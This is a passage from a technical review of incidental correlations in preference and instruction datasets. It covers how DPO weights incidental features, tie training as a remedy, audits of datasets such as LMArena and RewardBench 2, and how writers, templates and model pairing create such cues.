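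*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) raises a different objection, that the argument also applies to phrases longer than a single word. Suppose a dataset has four reviews, with "good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the data satisfy the competency premise, yet a model can classify every review correctly by memorising two-word combinations. Balancing those combinations as well only moves the problem to longer phrases, since a longer context can overturn "not bad" too. If the argument is extended to phrases of every length, anything a model could rely on is spurious.

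The premise fits open-ended responses even less well. An auditor could choose a response feature, such as whether the response contains code, and compute $z$ for every word in the prompts. Suppose 20% of all responses contain code, but 85% of responses to prompts with "elucidate" do. With 2,000 occurrences of the word, $z$ is about 73. But "Python" would also get a very high score, and a good assistant should write code more often when someone mentions Python. The test can't separate the two words because it measures departure from an even spread of code across all prompts, which nobody wants. It is still a reasonable way to list candidates for a person to review.

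### How DPO learns incidental features

Moya and colleagues don't need a rule for which features are incidental. They assume the division and ask what DPO does with it. In their analysis, a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response, some of them core features and some incidental. People's preferences would not change if someone altered the incidental features and left the core ones alone. The model is a log-linear policy, which means that the probability of a response grows with a weighted sum of its features:

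$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Training can change only the weights $\theta$. This is a strong simplification, since a real language model can also change the features themselves.

Write $\Delta$ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $w$ for the change in the weights from the reference model. For this model, the DPO loss becomes

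$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta)$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences. At the start $w$ is zero, so each pair's difference is scaled by one half, and the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average difference $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta]$. If chosen responses are longer on average, this step increases the weight on length.

Later steps could undo that, so Moya and colleagues work out where training ends. For small margins, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. Putting this into the gradient and setting it to zero gives

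$$S\,w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]$$

With one feature of each kind, let $a$ be the core difference in a pair and $b$ the incidental difference. The incidental weight is then

$$w_b = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[b] - \mathbb{E}[ab]\,\mathbb{E}[a]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \mathbb{E}[ab]^2}$$

The numerator contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. Mean bias is the term with $\mathbb{E}[b]$, which is non-zero when chosen responses have more of the incidental feature than rejected ones on average. Leakage is the term with $\mathbb{E}[ab]$, which is non-zero when the incidental feature correlates with the core one.

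For a worked case, let the second moments $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ both be 1, the cross-moment $\mathbb{E}[ab]$ be 0.3 and the core mean $\mathbb{E}[a]$ be 0.5. Leaving out the common factor $2/\beta$, the weights are:

| Incidental mean | Core weight | Incidental weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.055 |
| 0.15 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.549 | −0.165 |

The weight in the last row is negative because chosen responses have less of the incidental feature than expected from their quality. Given how the two features correlate, a core mean of 0.5 should come with an incidental mean of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. When the actual mean is 0, the model learns to penalise the incidental feature.

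By the main theorem, the incidental weight is "generically" non-zero if either channel is open. More data from the same source doesn't remove this weight, because a larger sample only brings the model closer to the same optimum. The weight may still be small, and whether it does any harm depends on its size and on what changes after training. In the first row, if the incidental mean later flips from 0.2 to −0.2 and nothing else changes, the average margin falls from about 0.51 to about 0.46, which few users would notice.

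### When the labels depend only on quality

Moya and colleagues conclude that incidental weights come from the structure of the data and appear even without a misspecified objective. The middle row of the table gives a reason to doubt that this holds when every label reflects the real quality of the responses, though the conclusion can naturally be read that way.

Suppose people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model in the core feature alone, with a true weight $v$. If $a$ and $b$ are now the differences between two responses in random order, the first one wins with probability $\sigma(\beta v a)$, or about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta v a}{4}$ for small margins. Counting each difference as positive when the first response wins and negative when it loses, the averages over chosen-minus-rejected differences are

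$$\text{core mean} = \frac{\beta v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[a^2], \qquad \text{incidental mean} = \frac{\beta v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[ab]$$

The incidental mean is therefore 0.3 times the core mean, or 0.15, which is the value that makes the incidental weight zero. Both channels contribute, but their effects cancel. The result doesn't depend on small margins, because DPO in this setting is logistic regression. With unlimited data, it recovers the true weights if the labels come from a logistic model in those features, and the true incidental weight is zero.

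The theorem holds only "generically", which leaves room for exact cancellation. In the appendix, Moya and colleagues set this case aside because it occurs only on a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen means and moments would never produce it. But these values aren't chosen at random, and exact cancellation always occurs when labels follow the Bradley-Terry form and depend only on quality.

Their simulations are less decisive on this point than they look. In the main linear experiment, the simulated annotators responded to both the core and incidental features, so learning both was correct. In another run, the annotators responded only to core features. The incidental weights overshot, then drifted down, but were still above the predicted value when training stopped after 15,000 steps. We should expect roughly this if the optimum is zero and training hasn't reached it. In the worked case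 with a mean of 0.15, small gradient steps from zero first raise the incidental weight to about 0.056, when the core weight is 0.31, and then return it to zero. Stopping training partway through would therefore leave some incidental weight in the model.

A third simulation fits this account badly. Its labels also depended only on core features, yet with up to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy settled just below chance when the incidental link was reversed. Reversing the link would not have affected a model that gave incidental features no weight. The incidental features in this simulation probably contained information about the labels that the core features lacked.

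Several realistic departures bring the effect back:

- Annotators may reward the incidental feature itself. If they like brevity for its own sake, the incidental mean rises above 0.15, and at 0.2 the weight is 0.055.
- The model may not see the core feature clearly. Add noise to the core feature in the 0.15 case, so that its second moment doubles to 2, and the incidental weight becomes 0.079 although every label still depends on quality alone. The incidental feature is now useful extra evidence about quality.
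- The labels may not follow a Bradley-Terry model. If the better response always wins, however narrow its lead, the weights still cancel at the linearised optimum when the features are Gaussian, but nothing guarantees it in general.
- The two features may never vary separately. In one reward-model simulation by Moya and colleagues, a core feature with a true weight of 0.1 always differed together with an incidental one. Only the sum of the two weights affects the loss, so training from zero would give each of them 0.05.

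I expect the noisy core feature to be the most common of these in practice, because the quality of an answer is hard to judge from its text, while its length is easy to measure.

 

The neural-network experiment in the same paper works this way. Each core feature measured quality with noise as large as the spread of quality, while one incidental feature tracked quality almost exactly. When the link between the incidental feature and quality was reversed, the network was right about 25% of the time, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. The labels were not biased towards the incidental feature. The network relied on that feature because it predicted quality better than the core features did in the training data.

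### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which follows from the formula for $w_b$. They add ties to the dataset, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in incidental features, and toss a coin to decide which response in each pair to mark as chosen. They don't change the loss function.

Because the labels are random, ties favour neither direction and add nothing to the incidental mean, but they do add to the incidental second moment $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, which appears only in the denominator. Suppose a developer adds one tie for each ordinary pair, with incidental differences of the same typical size. The second moment per ordinary pair then rises from 1 to 2. In the case with an incidental mean of 0.2, the incidental weight falls from 0.055 to 0.026. The core weight rises slightly, from 0.484 to 0.492, which brings it closer to the 0.5 it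 would be if the model had only the core feature.

The loss on a single tie shows why random labels have this effect. If the model favours the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the longer answer is labelled as better and 2.13 when the shorter one is, or 1.13 on average. If the model has no preference, the loss is 0.69 either way. A wrong preference raises the loss by more than a right one lowers it, so training pushes the margin towards zero. The core weight doesn't change, because the two answers have equal core features.

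With one incidental feature, adding ties always shrinks its weight, because the numerator doesn't change. If there are several, the theorem needs an extra assumption to rule out ties that increase the weights on some incidental features through their correlations with others. The weights would reach zero only if ties far outnumbered ordinary pairs, which the model still needs to learn what quality is.

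### The hotel experiments

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues wrote a program that generates descriptions of two hotels and asks which one suits a given traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determine the right choice. Street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details do not, but in the training data they track the quality of the hotel almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, with DPO on 5,000 such pairs. They then tested it with the link intact, removed and reversed (accuracy in %):

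| Training data | Link intact | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With 30% ties, little incidental contrast | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With 30% ties, maximum incidental contrast | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The model relied on lobby sizes and street numbers even though every ordinary label followed the hotel's real quality, so a model can learn to use incidental features without mislabelled data. This is probably because judging quality requires weighing price, distance and amenities against a traveller's needs, whereas several incidental details each indicate quality almost directly. The model also made only one pass through the data. It still learned something about quality, since it scored 64.2%, well above chance, when the link between the incidental details and quality was reversed.

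The ties account for a large part of the improvement, and the extra training data alone can't explain it. Both sets of ties were the same size, but training on the set with maximum contrast gave almost 10 points higher accuracy on the reversed test. In a separate sweep over the share of ties, accuracy on that test rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties. About half of that gain came by the time ties made up 10% of the pairs.

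In the last row, the model trained on high-contrast ties did better with the link reversed than with it removed, although reversal seems like the harder test. The linear account may explain why. When the link is reversed, two hotels of similar quality also have similar incidental details, so a small leftover weight on those details rarely changes the decision. When the link is removed, the details are random, and a large chance difference in lobby size can decide a close comparison.

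A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than anything likely in ordinary preference data. The program that generated the hotels also had access to their exact quality, so it could produce near-ties. With real responses, somebody has to judge that two answers are equally good. An annotator swayed by length will call the longer one better, so the pair that would have corrected the bias is not recorded as a tie.

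## How common the correlations are: audits of instruction and preference datasets

No study has measured how common incidental correlations are in the data used to train assistants, whether per dataset or per record. The evidence comes from a few audits of open datasets, in which researchers looked for features that predict which response people chose or that occur together unexpectedly often. They found predictive features in almost every preference dataset they audited, but many of these features may be part of what made a response better. Researchers have studied instruction data much less.

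### Features that predict people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven open preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. One draws on two releases of votes, with about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Another infers preferences from Reddit upvotes. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked with models about questions of values. The other three are HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tülu 3's preference mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the audit mostly covers requests on which people could reasonably disagree.

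Movva and colleagues derived their list of features from the data, whereas many audits start from suspected features such as length or politeness. For each pair of responses, they computed embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the responses' content, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each difference from about 4 of 32 features. A language model described each feature, for example as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. A second model labelled 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers kept a feature if the labels correlated with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed.

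For each feature they then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ measures how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature such as headings from getting credit merely because answers with headings are longer. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the feature's effect on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that A is chosen, which is hard to read as a probability. The researchers therefore also computed how much the predicted chance of being chosen changes, on average, when a response has more of the feature than its rival and the difference in length stays the same. Some of the results were:

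| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen (points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
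| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The sustainability result is a good example of an incidental correlation. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they probably weren't objecting to environmentalism. The examples suggest that models brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the prompt. Annotators had good reason to prefer the other answer, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

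The LMArena result for refusals is different in that the votes may well express what users wanted. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and users overwhelmingly voted for the response that complied, a preference most developers don't want to teach. A reward model trained on the data learned this pattern. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

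The direction of a correlation also varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of being chosen on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it. The correlations found in one preference dataset are therefore a poor guide to those in another.

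These features explain choices much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On LMArena, the features reached 0.700 and a reward model with access to the full text reached 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features don't capture most of what predicts people's choices there. The remainder could be quality, other incidental features or both. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which used a similar method on six datasets, also reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the predictive signal.

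### Asking a model for the reasons

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and asked why the person might have preferred the chosen response in each. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which the researchers merged into broader categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%.

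These results show which explanations recur, but not which features predict choices. GPT-4o was told which response had been chosen, and the study did not test whether rejected responses were less clear or thorough. Formatting is not among the seven most common categories, although Movva and colleagues found that it had a large effect on the same platform. GPT-4o may have counted headings and lists as clarity, or favoured respectable reasons over superficial ones.

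Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain choices from the dataset. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. However, the alternatives were "other reasons" and reasons sampled from other comparisons, so this mainly shows that GPT-4o's reasons fitted the pairs they were written for.

### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for surface patterns. GPT-4o reads examples in batches of 40, without their labels, proposes patterns such as "more than three bullet points", and writes each one as a short piece of code. The code then checks every example in the same way, which avoids the mistakes a model can make when counting or spotting words.

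After removing near-duplicates, the program tests each pattern against each label on 70% of the data, with a correction for the number of tests. It keeps a pattern only if the association also holds in the remaining 30%. The pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, where

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of examples with the label among those that have the pattern and those that lack it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

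Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

| Part | Significant patterns | Example | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
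| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

In the Focus part, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected. Combined with the odds ratio, this implies that about 42% of shorter responses were rejected, so length is a strong cue. Responses with more than three bullet points showed a similar pattern.

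Long and heavily formatted responses are usually the wrong choice in Focus. This is the opposite of reward models' known bias towards formatted answers, although Ravuru and Srivastava say that the result recovers that bias. A reward model with the usual bias would do badly on Focus, while one that preferred short, plain answers could do well without judging quality. Because the benchmark is a test set, its correlations affect the scores reward models get and not what they learn in training.

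The odds ratio of 161 is less informative than it looks, because it presumably reflects a correction for small samples. Every response with that pattern in the held-out data was a chosen response, which would normally make the ratio infinite. The figure also applies only to refusals about personal information. For apologetic language in general, the odds ratio was 25.5. Refusing to disclose someone's personal details is often the right response, so the correlation may reflect what the benchmark is meant to test. The apology is easier to call incidental, since a model can refuse without apologizing.

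Some of the significant patterns overlap, so their number isn't a count of separate correlations. The Focus list, for example, includes both "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words". In Ties, responses that contain a Harry Potter house name have an odds ratio of 3.6 for being chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but a house name could be the right answer to one of the questions.

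Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether models trained on classification data relied on the patterns. They had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured how the model's prediction changed. Of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On IMDB film reviews, BERT relied on none of the eight patterns that could be tested, although the dataset's patterns had an average odds ratio above 5. These patterns were words such as "superb", and the rest of a review usually conveys the same opinion. A large odds ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a model relies on a pattern. They did not run this test on RewardBench 2.

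### When longer answers are better

People may choose longer answers because they like length or because longer answers contain more of what they asked for. The raw skew cannot distinguish these explanations. In the invented example below, each dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the longer response is the chosen one in 56% of them:

| More complete response | Dataset A: pairs | Dataset A: longer one chosen | Dataset B: pairs | Dataset B: longer one chosen |
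|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 500 | 80% | 400 | 80% |
| The shorter one | 300 | 20% | 400 | 30% |
| Neither | 200 | 50% | 200 | 60% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 56% | 1,000 | 56% |

In dataset A, people judge by completeness and ignore length. They choose the longer response more often only because it is more often the more complete one. In dataset B, longer responses are no more likely than shorter ones to be the more complete, but people somewhat prefer length itself, as their choices between equally complete responses show. An auditor who sees only the bottom row cannot tell the two datasets apart.

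To separate length from quality, an auditor has to compare responses of equal quality, including correctness, completeness and relevance to the prompt. The responses also need to match on other features that vary with length, such as formatting and tone. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) write in *From Weights to Words* that the options people choose between usually differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which difference accounts for the choice.

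Movva and colleagues control only for length. On LMArena, the two responses normally come from different models, and a stronger model might both write better answers and use more headings. Some of the 19-point effect of formatting could therefore be due to model quality. Comparing responses within the same pair of models would partly solve this problem, though a model's better answers might still be its more heavily formatted ones.

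A more direct test is to edit a response so that only one feature changes, then ask people to compare the two versions. An auditor could test formatting by adding headings and bullet points without changing the wording, or test length by adding sentences that repeat what the answer already says. None of these audits ran this test with human judges. Even careful edits can change more than the intended feature, since padding may also make an answer harder to follow. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the same limitation in their edits for classifiers.

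Rating quality separately is cheaper, but length may also influence the raters. If they give long answers extra marks for completeness, the analysis will count part of the length bias as quality. Controlling for length can cause the opposite error. When extra words make an answer more complete, the control also removes some of the effect of quality.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle what a model will learn, because a model can pick up a feature that doesn't cause people's choices, as Movva and colleagues note.

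### Unexpected pairs in instruction data

Instruction data has no chosen or rejected label to test features against, but an auditor can look for concepts that occur together more often than expected. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this using a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. When the model processes a text, the autoencoder indicates which of about 61,500 labelled concepts appear in it. The tool uses the same set of concepts for any text, whereas Movva and colleagues trained new features for each dataset.

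For each pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, the tool computes normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts that contain concept $i$ and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if two concepts always occur together and 0 if they are independent. If each occurs in 1% of texts, and half of the texts with one also contain the other, the score is about 0.74. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers look for concepts with a high score but dissimilar labels.

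To test the method, the researchers planted a few artificial correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 990 documents from the Pile, a large pretraining collection. The method recovered them. A language model asked to read the same texts and list unexpected correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the documents.

Jiang and colleagues then searched Tülu 3's training data and found that maths prompts in a particular format tend to be paired with responses containing "I hope it is correct". The trained model had also learned this link. This is a prompt–response correlation, like the one between "elucidate" and code.

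High-scoring pairs still need human inspection. With 61,500 concepts, there are about 1.9 billion possible pairs, so some will score highly by chance. Unlike the z-statistic, NPMI doesn't account for how many texts a score is based on. Two concepts that each occur once, in the same text, get the maximum score of 1. Many real correlations are harmless. On the Pile, for example, the method linked question-and-answer text to software, mostly because the Pile includes Stack Exchange discussions.

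Jiang et al. and Murray et al. both found their instruction-data examples in Tülu 3, a natural choice because Ai2 released all the data. Their results do not show how often similar correlations occur in other instruction datasets.

### What a prevalence rate would require

The rate of correlations in a dataset depends on how many features are counted, which in turn depends on the search. Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment when their autoencoder had room for 32, and 72 in the same dataset when it had room for 128. They chose the smaller size because its features were less redundant and the extra ones did not improve predictions.

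Each method also misses certain kinds of features. Ravuru and Srivastava's code can count words and punctuation, but it cannot recognise topics or most differences in style. Because it uses only basic text operations, it would also miss a recurring grammatical pattern such as a noun followed by two adjectives. Finding nothing in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 is therefore inconclusive. The labels available to Jiang and colleagues may have gaps around harmful content, because the company that made the autoencoder removed many harmful features.

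Movva and colleagues' main analysis uses only the responses, not the prompts, so it can miss a feature that people like in answers to some prompts and dislike in answers to others. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, including interactions between prompts and responses raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The audit also excluded non-English text.

A correlation can matter even when few records contain it, so counting affected records would not solve the problem. The roughly 250 invention records make up about 0.03% of Tülu 3's data, yet the trained model gave a wrong answer about Franklin's lightning rod. A useful rate would have to combine how many correlations a dataset contains, how strong they are and whether models learn them. Checking whether models learn them requires training and testing models, which takes much more compute than searching text.

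Most of the datasets behind commercial assistants are closed, so outside researchers cannot audit them. The developers of these datasets may remove more incidental correlations through careful curation, or they may introduce more by combining data from many sources. Audits of open datasets cannot show which effect is larger.

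## How collection and curation create the correlations

An audit can find correlations in a finished dataset but seldom shows where they came from. Many come from ordinary decisions about who writes the examples, how to pair responses and what to discard. For assistant data, researchers have direct evidence about two of these steps, having models write the responses and pairing responses from two different models. Most of the evidence about human writers, filtering and the choice of sources comes from labelled datasets, so applying it to assistants is partly inference. There is even less evidence about templates.

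### Human writers

Someone paid to write hundreds of hypotheses will look for quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues inferred several of these from the words in SNLI. A worker who needs an entailed hypothesis can make the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or a guitar into an instrument. For a neutral one, the worker can add a purpose or an adjective that the premise doesn't support. An even easier way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MultiNLI shows a similar trend. Deleting words probably helped produce the word-overlap cue that HANS later tested.

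Writers also copy from their guidelines. SNLI's guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave three sample hypotheses: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The samples contain a general noun, a purpose and an incompatible activity, and the writers then used all three devices.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of copying in 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. They found the most common wording pattern among each dataset's guideline examples and counted how often it recurred in the data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the guideline examples and about 60% of the collected items. In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all the guideline examples on duration used "how long", as did 88% of the duration questions that workers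 wrote.

Not all of this is copying. For several datasets, the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", a common way to begin an English question. In one of them, MultiRC, the pattern covers 14% of the guideline examples and 38% of the training questions, so the guidelines can hardly explain it. Better evidence that the guidelines influence workers comes from a comparison on two of the datasets, in which workers used the usual pattern much less often when the guidelines contained no examples.

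These patterns also affect models. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the pretrained language model T5 only on items with the pattern. Over the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model's average F1 score was 52.6 on test items with the pattern and 44.0 on the rest. The larger model scored 54.5 and 50.0, and its gap shrank to 1.4 points with the full training data.

A dataset often has only a few writers, who all follow the same guidelines. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets with known writers. One of these, OpenBookQA, has about 5,500 science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. When the researchers tested BERT on questions by occasional writers whose work it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample.

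Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers' questions were simply harder. They took prolific writers one at a time and moved up to 30% of each one's questions into the training data, removing an equal number of other examples. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, a similar dataset. The model had evidently lacked exposure to the writer, since accuracy would have stayed low if the questions were merely hard. In MultiNLI, where 380 people wrote about 400,000 examples, the same change made little difference.

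Teams that hire people to write assistant responses also use guidelines and small groups of trusted writers, so similar effects are likely in their data. A batch of a few hundred specialised responses is more like OpenBookQA than MultiNLI. The employee who apologises in every billing reply is the extreme case.

### Models as writers

Having a model write the data is cheaper than paying people, but it replaces the habits of many writers with those of one. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), three models received the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and wrote hypotheses for a third of its captions. The researchers then trained a BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier on each writer's data and tested it on everyone's. Guessing would be right about a third of the time (accuracy in %):

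| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Labels were easier to predict from each model's hypotheses than from the crowd workers'. Every classifier trained on one writer's hypotheses also did better than guessing on every other writer's, so the models and crowd workers share some cues. These cues may come from the captions and instructions they were all given, or from SNLI being in the models' pretraining data. Proebsting and Poliak found that the models' hypotheses had few words in common with SNLI's for the same captions, which rules out verbatim copying, but a model could still have learned the dataset's style.

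The models used fewer devices than people did and repeated them more often. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. "Sleeping", the crowd workers' most frequent give-away for the same label, occurs 1,747 times in an equally large part of SNLI. Some of the models' give-away words, including "There", "sitting" and "couch", appear in both the prompt and the guideline example about the dogs, so models seem to copy examples much as people do.

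Open-ended responses also reflect their writer's habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Name That Dataset with assistants in place of image collections. They collected answers to the same prompts from five assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to identify which assistant wrote each answer. It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

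Formatting and length explain little of this. For four open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to write a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text. Shuffling the words in each answer made little difference, so word choice alone accounts for much of the accuracy.

A model's writing habits appear throughout an instruction dataset if that model writes all of it, but they become correlated with particular prompts if different models write different batches. Sun and colleagues report that a model trained on another model's text can inherit many of that model's habits. Developers can also feed a habit back into training by reusing model outputs, which helped spread one released assistant's habit of mentioning goblins.

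### Templates

To turn an existing dataset into instruction data, developers often write a template, a fixed phrase with a slot for each example. Suppose "Give the gist of" always introduces a news article with a one-sentence answer, while "Explain" always introduces a science question with a long answer. A model could then learn to base the length of its answer on the opening words. Someone who asks for the gist of a ten-page contract may get one sentence when the contract needs a paragraph.

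The link between wording and task weakens only if the same phrasing appears with several tasks. Adding more phrasings for each task doesn't necessarily break it. If news has ten phrasings and science has ten different ones, the wording still identifies the task perfectly, though the model has more to learn before it can use the wording.

This is mostly inferred from the mechanism. The closest evidence is the associations Tülu 3 learned with a maths prompt format and with the word "elucidate". Neither isolates the effect of a template, because the batches also differ in subject.

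### Pairing responses from two models

Developers can build preference data without judging responses by taking every chosen response from a larger model and every rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. The label then depends only on which model wrote the response, so any difference between the two models' styles predicts the label.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have headings and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Someone who guesses that the response with headings is the chosen one, or the one without if headings are more common among rejected responses, and who tosses a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

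$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for independently sampled responses, but it applies to any preference dataset, because the share of pairs where only the chosen response has headings minus the share where only the rejected one does always equals $p_c - p_r$. With a single pair of models, the gap depends on how often each model uses headings, so adding prompts of the same kind does not shrink it.

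Gaps in different subjects can also cancel out across the whole dataset. For example, the larger model might use headings 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one in maths and 40 points less often in coding. If there are equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, headings don't predict the label overall, but they predict it 70% of the time within each subject. A language model can easily distinguish maths from code, so it could learn a separate rule for each subject.

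To measure such cues, Curci and colleagues took the prompts of an existing preference dataset and had various pairs of models write new responses:

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen one is longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | The same models | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87% | 723 |
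| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 44% | −8 |

Length is a strong cue for the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not for the OLMo2 pairs. For one OLMo2 pair on school maths problems, a classifier using only 11 formatting features, such as bold text, still separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, the AUC was 1.00. They sampled the responses with little randomness, which probably made each model's formatting more regular than usual.

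Style may predict these labels better than quality does. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks size-based labels against known answers. Those answers could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both responses in the other pairs were wrong. Among the pairs that could be ranked, the larger model had the better answer in 66% to 67% of reasoning problems and 85% to 89% of agentic tasks, in which a model acts in several steps. The label therefore records exactly which model wrote each response, but it is a noisy record of correctness on reasoning problems. Noise in the core feature is also one of the conditions under which DPO gives weight to incidental features.

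### Whether the generator cue does harm

Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo2 model with DPO on each version of the data. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.1. Across all the models they trained, those trained on single-pair data also ranked their training pairs correctly far more often. An easy cue would produce both the good ranking and the poor benchmark results. But the original data had both a judge and more writers, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

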